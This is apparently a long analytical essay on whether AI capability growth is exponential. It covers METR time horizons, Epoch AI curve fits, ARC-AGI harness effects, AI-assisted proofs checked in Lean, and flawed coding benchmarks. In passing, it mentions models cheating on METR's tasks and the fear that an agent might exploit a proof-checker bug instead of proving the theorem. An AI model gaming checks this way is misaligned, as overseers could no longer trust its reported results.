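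Frontier trends usually include only the models that set a record when they came out. This makes sense for measuring what the best AI can do, but it makes random error look like progress. Suppose each score has a standard error of two points. If two equally good models compete for the record, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. With ten, it will be about 3.1 points too high. Going from two such models to ten over two years would therefore add about a point a year to the trend. That is far too little to explain the index's 14 points a year, but it is about 40% of the difference between 14 and OpenAI's 16.4. A line of records also can't fall, so it hides any release that was worse than its predecessor.

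The choice of models has an even larger effect on estimates of acceleration. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic uses the company's own version of the index and has a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, Infobae reports. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart with several selections of models. One version allowed for a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than its earlier Opus line, and the slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before it. Zvi accepts that the released models alone could fit a one-off step at Mythos with no change in pace. He thinks the unreleased models in METR's data rule this out, but outsiders cannot examine most of those data. METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison.

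### Predictions that could decide

A prediction can settle the dispute only if it differs from the competing predictions by more than the measurement error. The table starts from a horizon of 40 hours in September 2026. The steady exponential doubles every 3.6 months, and the logistic curves would double at the same rate if they were far below their ceilings. In the second row, the first doubling also takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

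| Prediction | September 2027 | September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential | 400 hours | 4,100 hours |
| Faster than exponential | 580 hours | 55,000 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling 1,000 hours | 300 hours | 810 hours |
| Logistic, ceiling 200 hours | 140 hours | 190 hours |
| Return to threefold growth a year | 120 hours | 360 hours |

A measurement with an error of a factor of 2.5 could not separate the first three rows in September 2027, but could easily do so a year later. People who expect a ceiling need to say roughly where it is, because a ceiling at 200 hours would show within a year, while one at 100,000 hours would take several. Those who expect faster-than-exponential growth need to say how quickly the doubling time will shrink. If each doubling took only 1% less time than the last, their prediction would be almost the same as the steady exponential for years.

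The last row comes from *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis which argues that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year afterwards. It predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a sizeable share of companies' training compute. The prediction is useful because outsiders could check its date and its cause separately. Growth has not slowed so far, but the period the prediction covers has more than a year left.

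The uneven reading can't be tested on a single horizon, so its supporters would have to name two kinds of work in advance, such as programming with tests and designing research, and predict that the gap between their horizons will keep growing. Even if one horizon doubled every four months and the other every eight, the ratio between them would grow only 2.8-fold in a year, barely more than the error in one measurement. Human judges would also need to mark old and new models' work together, so that a change in the judges' standards isn't mistaken for a change in the models.

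All sides would need to agree on how to treat cheating before the results came in. Even then, the data may show a slowdown long before they show what kind it is. In September 2027, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 200 hours and a return to threefold growth would be almost indistinguishable, at 140 and 120 hours. A year later they would still be within a factor of two of each other, even though the logistic curve would be close to its ceiling while the other kept growing at the same rate.

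## Whether reasoning models were a single jump or a lasting speed-up

AI progress sped up in 2024, around the time OpenAI released the first reasoning model. Models may have made a single jump in ability and then kept improving at the old pace, or the pace itself may have risen permanently. If models had been gaining 6 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single jump of 5 points would keep them 5 points ahead of the old trend. A rise in the pace to 14 points a year would put them 8 points ahead after one year and 16 after two.

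A one-time gain can also arrive gradually. Reasoning training may be able to improve models only by a limited amount, and companies may have been achieving that improvement bit by bit since 2024. Progress would look just like a lasting speed-up until the gains ran out, and then growth would flatten. Ge and colleagues' model of base and reasoning capability describes a case of this kind. The exponential reading is correct only if the faster pace lasts. On the uneven reading, it may last, but only on the kinds of task that companies train their models to do.

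### Epoch AI's eight curves

In April 2026 Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and two scores it built with item response theory. One of those scores came from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML V2, on which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems. A straight line on any of these scales means steady progress. Epoch AI fitted eight curves of score against time to each measure.

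| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | a + bt, fitted separately to reasoning models and the rest | Constant in each group, with a jump allowed between them |
| Piecewise linear | a + bt, with at most one change of slope | Constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by equal steps |
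| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Rises, faster for larger p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Grows exponentially |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

None of these curves has a ceiling, so the study could show whether progress had sped up, but not whether a plateau would fit the data equally well.

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted the scores of models they had not been fitted to. For its own index, it fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far the curve missed the scores of the next six months. It then repeated the test, adding one model at a time, until it had used all the data. Unlike in Ge and colleagues' comparison, a curve gains no automatic advantage in this test from having many parameters. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping a model changed the ranking and tried four ways of preparing the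 data, such as counting only record-setting models or all the main releases from three companies, and the broad conclusions stayed the same.

Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On any single measure, though, several of the steadily steepening curves predicted about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Using separate lines also benefits from hindsight, since nobody in June 2024 knew that a new kind of model was coming and would need its own line.

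### The size of the jump

In September Epoch AI updated the comparison, but only for its own index. Record-setting reasoning models had gained 14 points a year, and record-setting models without reasoning had gained 6. On 12 September 2024, when o1-preview came out, the line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for the others was at about 132.6. The jump was just under 5 points, equal to four months of progress at the reasoning models' pace or almost nine months at the others' pace.

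These lines allow a rough split between the jump and the steeper slope. At the old pace, the frontier would have reached about 145 by September 2026. Adding the jump brings it to 150, which GPT-5 had already scored in August 2025. The reasoning line stood at almost 166 in September 2026, so the steeper slope accounts for about three quarters of the lead over the old trend, and a single jump in late 2024 is far too small to explain the record.

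A gradual one-time gain is harder to rule out. If it were running out, the record's rise should have slowed, and so far it hasn't. The record rose 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5, and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. These rates are approximate. Fable 5's score has a 90% interval of 159 to 166, which would allow anything from 11 to 19 points a year over the later period.

Epoch AI drew the line before GPT-6 Astra came out, so the model's score is a further check on it. The line predicted a score of about 165 for a record-setting model in early September, with a 90% interval of 162 to 171, and Astra scored 167.

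### Where progress did not speed up

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted scores best, which means that models improved steadily and reasoning models did not visibly change the pace. Epoch AI suggests this may be because the test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their recent reinforcement learning on work under such tight limits. The data from before reasoning models also cover only about a year, so a moderate speed-up could have gone unnoticed.

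WeirdML's tasks are also checkable, because a computer scores them. So if Epoch AI's explanation is right, checkability alone doesn't explain which tasks gain most. Companies would also have to train models for the conditions the test puts them in. The speed-up may therefore be even less general than Epoch AI's caveat about hard-to-verify work suggests.

### Was it the reasoning?

The timing fits reasoning models only roughly. Epoch AI points out that, within a few months, companies began to use much more reinforcement learning, spend more computing power on each answer, and have models write out their reasoning. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated the speed-up, from about 8 index points a year to about 15, to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. It also found a smaller speed-up in METR's horizons in October 2024. A method that fits two connected lines may date a sudden jump too early,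 because the steeper line has to start rising before the jump.

But models without reasoning also seem to have improved faster from mid-2024. By the scores in Epoch AI's September update, the best of them gained only about 3 points a year between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then 11 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, which came out eight months later. With so few models this may be chance, and the two rates would be about equal if the true scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 were both at the bottom of their error ranges. Companies may also have trained some of the later models on answers written by reasoning models. Still, this faster improvement is a reason not to credit the whole speed-up to longer thinking.

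More recent evidence comes from testing models without written-out reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("CoT" stands for chain of thought) reports Astra's results on 37 benchmarks, most of which required the model to start its response with the answer. Astra solved 92% of a set of abstract puzzles called ARC-AGI-1, while GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, had solved 28% under similar conditions. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the score rose from 1% to 55%. The average gain across all 37 benchmarks was almost 20 percentage points.

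The prompts differed, so part of the gain may come from better instructions, but these results are still hard to reconcile with the idea that everything except reasoning levelled off in 2024. They don't show that ordinary training on text is still improving models at the old rate, because the gains could also come from reinforcement learning, which changes the same weights. A model may learn to do in one step what it used to work out at length. If that happened, reasoning training does more than let models think for longer, and its gains need not stop when companies can no longer afford longer answers.

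### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests show the same change in abstract reasoning. François Chollet published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Language models' scores rose only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76%.

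The ARC Prize Foundation, which now runs the tests, launched a harder set of grid puzzles in March 2025 and a third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. The third version consists of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. The latest figures in the table come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

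| Version | Launch | Early best score | June 2026 | September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 0% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | under 10% | 89.2% | 95.0% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | about 0.5% | 1.5% | 62.7% or 99.9% | 100% |

Ten models released between June and November each scored 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, so it is saturated. ARC-AGI-2 took longer to solve. In December 2025 the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, solved 37.6% of it at $2.20 a task, according to an ARC Prize post reproduced by Longterm Wiki. A system that used extra software to refine Gemini 3 Pro's answers reached 54%, at $30 a task.

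If reasoning had been a single jump that got models through ARC-AGI-1, models should have taken much longer to master ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Both tests appeared after the first reasoning models, and the best models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched. The time from launch to near-perfect scores shrank from years to months across the three tests, but this doesn't show that progress keeps getting faster. How long a test stays hard depends on how far beyond current models its designers aim. Companies can also train models on similar puzzles and games, since a computer can check the results.

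A high score on one version of ARC-AGI is also a poor predictor of the score on the next. Inkling 2 Small, a model Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

### One model, two scores

The two September figures for ARC-AGI-3 are for the same model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness (the software around a model in a test) and 99.9% with another. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models, and a model keeps only the notes it chose to write down between moves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses the earlier part of long games.

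Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. In the Standard harness, the score varied from 17.5% at a low reasoning setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. On the games that both versions solved, Astra used about half as many tokens (word fragments) with the adapter.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when the model retained its reasoning and condensed old context. The model had scored only 7.8% in the official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons fair.

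Both positions are reasonable. The adapter result is the better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, while the Standard result is better for comparing models. But mixing the two is misleading. A widely shared comparison set Astra's adapter score of 99.9% beside Sol's Standard score of 7.8%, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage did the same. On the Standard harness, the rise was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

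Even the Standard harness has changed slightly. Around the beginning of June, when Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1.5%, ARC Prize reworded the prompt to invite models to carry information forward, according to its post *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. Scores from before and after that change are not strictly comparable.

Letting a model keep its reasoning between moves is a one-time improvement, because once the harness preserves all of the reasoning, there is nothing more to preserve. Some of the recent progress on long tasks probably comes from similar gains, even though it appears on charts as an improvement in the model released at the time. Such gains can sustain a trend only if engineers keep finding new ones.

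Scores on Humanity's Last Exam have risen more slowly, by about 20 percentage points over nine months of 2025. Longer reasoning helps less when a question depends on an obscure fact that the model never learned. But the exam is not much use for detecting a speed-up in 2024, because reasoning models already existed when it came out and older models score too close to zero to show how fast they had been improving.

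### How S-curves can add up to steady growth

If reasoning is one method among several, the index can keep rising after reasoning's own contribution has levelled off. Suppose three new methods start a year apart, with no more after that, and each eventually adds 15 points to the index. Each method's contribution follows an S-curve and takes a year to go from 12% to 88% of its 15 points.

| Year | Method A | Method B | Method C | Total | Gain over the year |
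|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | – |
| 1 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| 2 | 15 | 13 | 2 | 30 | 15 |
| 3 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 43 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 2 |
| 5 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | 0 |

The total climbs at a nearly constant pace for three years, even though the gain from each method levels off. The average pace is the size of each gain divided by the time between methods, so if new methods arrived every 18 months instead of every 12, growth would settle at 10 points a year. If five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, the steady stretch in this example would look like exponential growth, with time horizons doubling every four months.

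These curves are different from the S-curves that individual benchmark scores follow. Scores on the three ARC-AGI tests, for example, rose and saturated one after another, but a single method that improved steadily would produce the same pattern on a series of harder and harder tests. A series of saturated benchmarks is therefore no evidence that the underlying methods are running out, or that new ones keep arriving.

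The total gives very little warning before the series ends. In year 3 of the example it still rises by 13 points, although method C has already produced most of its gains. The warning sign is that the table has no fourth column, where a new method should by then have added its first 2 points. For real models, the equivalent sign would be shrinking gains from further reinforcement learning, measured with the same harness and on tests that are not near saturation, while no newer method has begun to help. AI companies could see this in their own experiments long before outsiders could.

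Outsiders have to wait for the overall trend to change. In mid-November 2026, Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models stood at 168, with a 90% interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record-setting model. If the lower end of that interval keeps rising as it has, a frontier that stopped at 168 would fall below it after a little over three months. A frontier that returned to the old pace of 6 points a year would fall below it after six to seven months. Neither result would prove that the series of new methods had ended, because the next one might only be late.

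## What the results in mathematics show

In July 2025, the best AI systems could earn a gold-medal score at the world's leading mathematics contest for school students, but they solved only about one in twenty of the hardest problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection. By November 2026, a mathematician working with Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. People can check results more reliably in mathematics than in any other field, which helps explain why AI has improved so quickly at it and limits what that improvement implies about other kinds of work.

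### From contests to research problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, and graders award up to seven points for each proof. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems earned 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems needed up to three days for some of them. A year later, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text of the problems within the contest's time limit. Only seven points were left to gain, so later olympiads could confirm the result but would be a poor measure of how fast models were improving.

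FrontierMath's top level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems written by mathematicians, each with a definite answer that a program can check. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from slightly different sets. Tier 4 began with 50 problems, but Astra was scored on a corrected set of 43, which Epoch AI published in June 2026 in an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to answer correctly, the early score of 5% would correspond to about 9% of the sound problems. The correction therefore explains little of the rise. It matters more for high scores, because the errors could have kept even a perfect model below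 60%.

A rise from 5% to 97.6% multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 770, but how much progress this represents depends on the benchmark's sharpness. If the benchmark were as sharp as the imaginary one in the first section, the rise would require a gain of 33 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index in 14 months, about twice the usual pace. A benchmark twice as sharp would require only 17 points, close to the usual pace.

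### Two open problems out of 68

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, ranging from minor puzzles to deep questions. Epoch AI compiled a set of 68 that were still open. GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget.

The same model can score 98% on one set and 3% on the other because the problems differ in kind. FrontierMath problems have known answers, so existing methods are enough to find them. Open problems may need methods that don't exist yet, and a few may have no proof at all. A FrontierMath answer can also be right when the reasoning behind it has gaps, while an Erdős problem usually requires a complete argument. The fixed budget matters too, since companies have spent far more on single famous problems.

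Both scores can fit on one scale of difficulty. Assuming the same sharpness as before, the Erdős set would be about 36 index points harder than Tier 4, and models gaining 14 points a year would solve half of it in about 15 months. It could take much longer, because open problems vary greatly in difficulty, which makes scores on them rise slowly.

The 66 failures are as informative as the two successes, because companies usually announce only the problems their models solve, and readers can't work out a success rate from those announcements.

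A problem listed as "open" can already have a published solution. In October 2025, the OpenAI manager Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues them, replied that he marks a problem as open when he personally doesn't know of a solution. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found published work that Bloom had missed. This kind of literature search is useful to mathematicians, but it doesn't produce new solutions.

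The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt soon made a stronger claim. He reported that GPT-5 had solved an open problem without human help, using techniques from a different area of algebraic geometry than usual. Peer review was still pending when The Decoder covered the result in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Schmitt's paper labels every paragraph as written by a person or an AI and links to the prompts, which is far more documentation than comes with most later claims.

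### What a Lean check establishes

Long proofs are hard to peer review. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for four years and said they were 99% sure it was correct. Hales then had a computer check the whole proof, a project that lasted from 2003 to 2014, as Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es* recounts.

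Most such projects now use Lean, a programming language in which people write both a mathematical statement and its proof. The software translates the text into a very simple logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of the translated proof. The kernel applies the same checks whatever the source of the proof, so a checked proof from an unreliable language model is as sound as one from a great mathematician.

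A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists the gaps this leaves. A file can include an extra axiom that assumes what the file should prove. The placeholder "sorry" lets through an unproved step and everything built on it, and some shortcuts leave part of the checking to other software. A single command lists every axiom a theorem uses, so extra assumptions are easy to find.

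Confirming that the formal statement matches its title is harder and requires someone who knows the subject. For example, Lean gives 1/0 the value 0, so a carelessly written conjecture can be true for reasons unrelated to the intended one.

The checking software can also have faults. According to Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026), AI models became very good at finding bugs during 2026, which led to a short burst of bug discoveries in Lean's kernel and other checkers. Some people feared that an AI agent would exploit a bug instead of writing the proof, much as models cheat on METR's tasks. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to. The usual protection is to run a proof through several checkers written separately, since they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner added a stronger protection, a checker called con-leche that comes with a proof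 that it can never accept a false theorem.

Proof checkers cannot establish that a result is new. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent eleven days writing a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved in the 1990s. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 30,300 intermediate theorems, while people supplied the one-line statement of the goal and occasional comments about priorities. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a human effort to write such a proof since 2024, compiled the code himself. He thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. But the result shows how little time and human effort formal checking now takes. Hales's project took more than eleven years, although the theorems and tools are too different for a precise comparison.

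### Zeta zeros, Navier–Stokes and 722 manuscripts

The research claims of 2026 differ widely in how much people contributed. On 10 August, Anthropic published a paper on the Riemann zeta function that names its model, Claude, as the author. The paper, Claude (2026), states that Claude produced and verified the argument, that Jarred Sumner posed the problem and guided the investigation, and that the mathematicians Ralph Furman and Levent Alpöge take responsibility for communicating the result. Claude was originally asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but found a lesser result along the way. Anthropic reports that a Lean version of this result passed the standard tool for comparing statements. The company did not expect the methods to lead to a proof of the hypothesis.

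OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September, when it announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth for ever or can "blow up". Hours before the announcement, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had described the progress he had made with Alpöge, which built on a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Lean played a major part in both projects, and OpenAI had written its full result in Lean.

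OpenAI said it took up the problem after hearing that other researchers were close to a solution, and it reportedly used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars. Buckmaster said that OpenAI followed the same route as he and Alpöge, who had been working with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Some critics allege that OpenAI drew on unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly denies. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on 21 November many people considered the result credible but nobody had formally recognised it.

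What the result implies about AI depends partly on who deserves the credit, which Lean cannot determine. The agents showed great originality if they found the route alone, but if they followed a route that people had opened, they carried out an extremely difficult plan that people had chosen, which is still remarkable. The public record fits the second description better, since Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's programme came first.

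On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model. They include a result on where the zeta function can have zeros and a proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, citing Scientific American, describes significant progress on problems related to prime numbers. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that the others could contain errors. The warning matters because a referee who spent one week on each manuscript would need 14 years to check them all.

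### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function takes a complex number s, which has a real and an imaginary part, and its zeros (the points where it equals zero) determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Some zeros are well understood and lie at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half:

if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not −2, −4, −6, …, then Re(s) = 1/2

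The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the function has no finite value at that point.

Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 in a four-page note, together with 17 million lines of Lean. He says he spent about six weeks steering Claude towards promising approaches while Claude developed the arguments. He credits Claude with ideas such as setting the length of a chain of "theta lifts", a construction from number theory, to the square root of a quantity X, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). He admits to a limited command of some of the mathematics and writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

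This account of who did what comes from Alpöge alone. He works for Anthropic, which had begun trading on the stock market the day before, and the note does not identify the version of Claude he used. The correctness of the proof does not depend on his word. Buzzard had published four questions to ask of any proof "checked in Lean" eight days earlier, and on 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all of them. (Mathlib is the shared library of mathematics written in Lean.)

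| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | It is Mathlib's own definition, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools matched the theorem to Mathlib's definition |
| Is the proof valid? | Several separately written checkers accepted it, including con-leche |

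Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, wrote the formal statement of the Riemann Hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to Alpöge's argument. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. Another hit its default limit on computing steps in 5 of the 175,187 modules, but accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

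The communities' statement supersedes several news reports from those days that call the proof unverified. Xataka reports that Sutherland told Scientific American the chance of an error was about zero. The verified result also includes a generalized version of the hypothesis, but only for one family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Alpöge hopes to extend the method further but has not yet done so.

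Mathematicians' understanding of the proof is at a much earlier stage. Alex Kontorovich, who chairs the mathematics department at Rutgers University, normally reads a paper line by line and ends up knowing why the theorem is true. When asked whether he understood this proof, he answered "Not yet", according to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). Martin Bridson, the president of the Clay Institute, expects the path from the announcement to real understanding to be long and difficult. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, who repeated the computer checks, has circulated a draft explanation. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reports that there was still no complete explanation on 25 November.

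The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and general acceptance among mathematicians, so the listing does not indicate doubt about the proof.

A proof produced without AI may also exist. Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, responded to the announcement by releasing an attempt he had worked on alone for 12 years. He had planned to spend about another year on it and warned that the rushed draft could contain errors, Business Today reports. If his argument holds up, human mathematicians were already getting close to a proof of the hypothesis, and Claude's contribution was to reach one in weeks rather than years.

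### Why a list of theorems is not a growth rate

Counting solved problems doesn't give a growth rate for AI's mathematical ability, because the problems differ in size and there is no common unit for adding them up. Going from one famous theorem in September to 722 manuscripts in October does not mean that AI became hundreds of times better at mathematics in a month. The amount companies spend on each problem has also changed, and outsiders rarely know by how much.

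A few areas of mathematics have numerical records. For example, computer scientists measure the difficulty of multiplying two n × n tables of numbers by an exponent ω, where the work grows roughly as n^ω. The method taught in schools gives ω = 3, and Volker Strassen lowered it to 2.81 in 1969. Between 1990 and 2024, the best bound fell only from 2.376 to 2.371. A result claimed in 2026 would lower it to 2.25, an improvement almost thirty times as large as the total over those 34 years. But the record moves in rare jumps, so one more does not establish a trend. The exponent also cannot fall below 2, however capable the models become.

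Most famous problems lack even that much of a scale, because they go from unsolved to solved in a single step. People can't see how close a model is to solving one, and once it is solved, they can't use it to measure further progress. In 2026, for example, rival proofs appeared on the relation between VP and VNP, which are algebraic counterparts of the classes P and NP. Roughly, VP contains formulas that are easy to compute, and the question is whether every formula in the apparently harder class VNP is easy too. Claimed proofs like these also count for little until someone else has checked the argument.

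Language models did not level off at contest problems or at recombining published proofs, so any ceiling on their progress in mathematics must be higher than that. Such a ceiling remains possible. FrontierMath can't reveal one because models have run out of problems there. A handful of famous successes can't either, because companies would keep announcing their best results even if the typical result had stopped improving.

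The exponential and uneven readings both predicted rapid progress in mathematics, so the successes do little to decide between them. Lean lets companies score attempted proofs inexpensively and with almost no room for cheating, and the uneven reading predicts that training works best under those conditions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence that an AI can run a company or choose a research strategy than a human's proof would be of that person's general intelligence.

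Within mathematics, AI has been better at proving results than at explaining them, which gives some support to the view that progress is uneven. A program can check a proof, but only a reader can judge whether an explanation is clear. In the summer, Buckmaster and Alpöge had Lean-checked results on equations closely related to Navier–Stokes within a week, then worked for weeks to make the AI-written arguments readable. The Riemann proof came with 17 million lines of code and four pages of prose. Part of the difference may reflect priorities, since Alpöge chose to publish before writing a proper account.

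Epoch AI's Erdős set could come closer to measuring a rate of progress if later models attempted it with the same budget. With so few problems solved, a rise from 2 to 4 could easily be chance, but a rise to 20 could not. Later models may also learn the first two solutions from the internet, so only the 66 problems Astra failed to solve would be a fair test.

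## How coding benchmarks compare with real software and research work

Coding benchmarks score models almost entirely on whether their code passes tests. Code that passes may still be badly written or useless to the person who asked for it, whereas a proof that Lean accepts is correct. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the work of the companies' own employees. Comparing these figures with benchmark scores can show whether performance on real work trails the benchmarks by a steady margin or falls further behind every month.

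### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description and the code as it was before the developers fixed it, then edits the code. Tests that the model has not seen check whether its changes fix the problem without breaking anything else. The best score rose from o3's 72% to about 81% with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

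On 23 February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the benchmark and said it was no longer useful as a measure of coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

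Flawed tests hold scores down because they may require details that the problem description never mentions, such as a particular function name. A model that solved every problem correctly but couldn't guess these details would score about 84% at most. A model trained on the original fix can reproduce the details from memory, which raises its score. Near the top of the scale, a higher score may therefore reflect better memory instead of better programming. Memorisation may also explain some of the earlier rise in scores, but the flawed tests can't, since they were there all along.

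OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests for AI models, had released it in 2025. Its problems are longer, and some come from private code that models are unlikely to have seen. GPT-5 solved about 23% of the problems at launch. Using private code helps prevent memorisation, but hidden tests can still reject correct solutions.

Even a sound test checks only part of what developers care about. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a summary of METR's research, software project maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests. Their reasons included poor code quality and violations of project conventions.

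A stricter standard like this can reduce a time horizon much more than it reduces a benchmark score. If reviewers rejected half of all passing work, a score of 80% would fall to 40%. But if they rejected half at every task length, the model would succeed at most half the time on even the shortest tasks, so it would no longer have a 50% time horizon.

### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

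In its November report, OpenAI estimates how often agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The table shows that the rates differ greatly between kinds of work. It combines OpenAI's figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some rows describe broad categories and others a single kind of task.

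| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Code for inference and serving (running models for users) | 25% |

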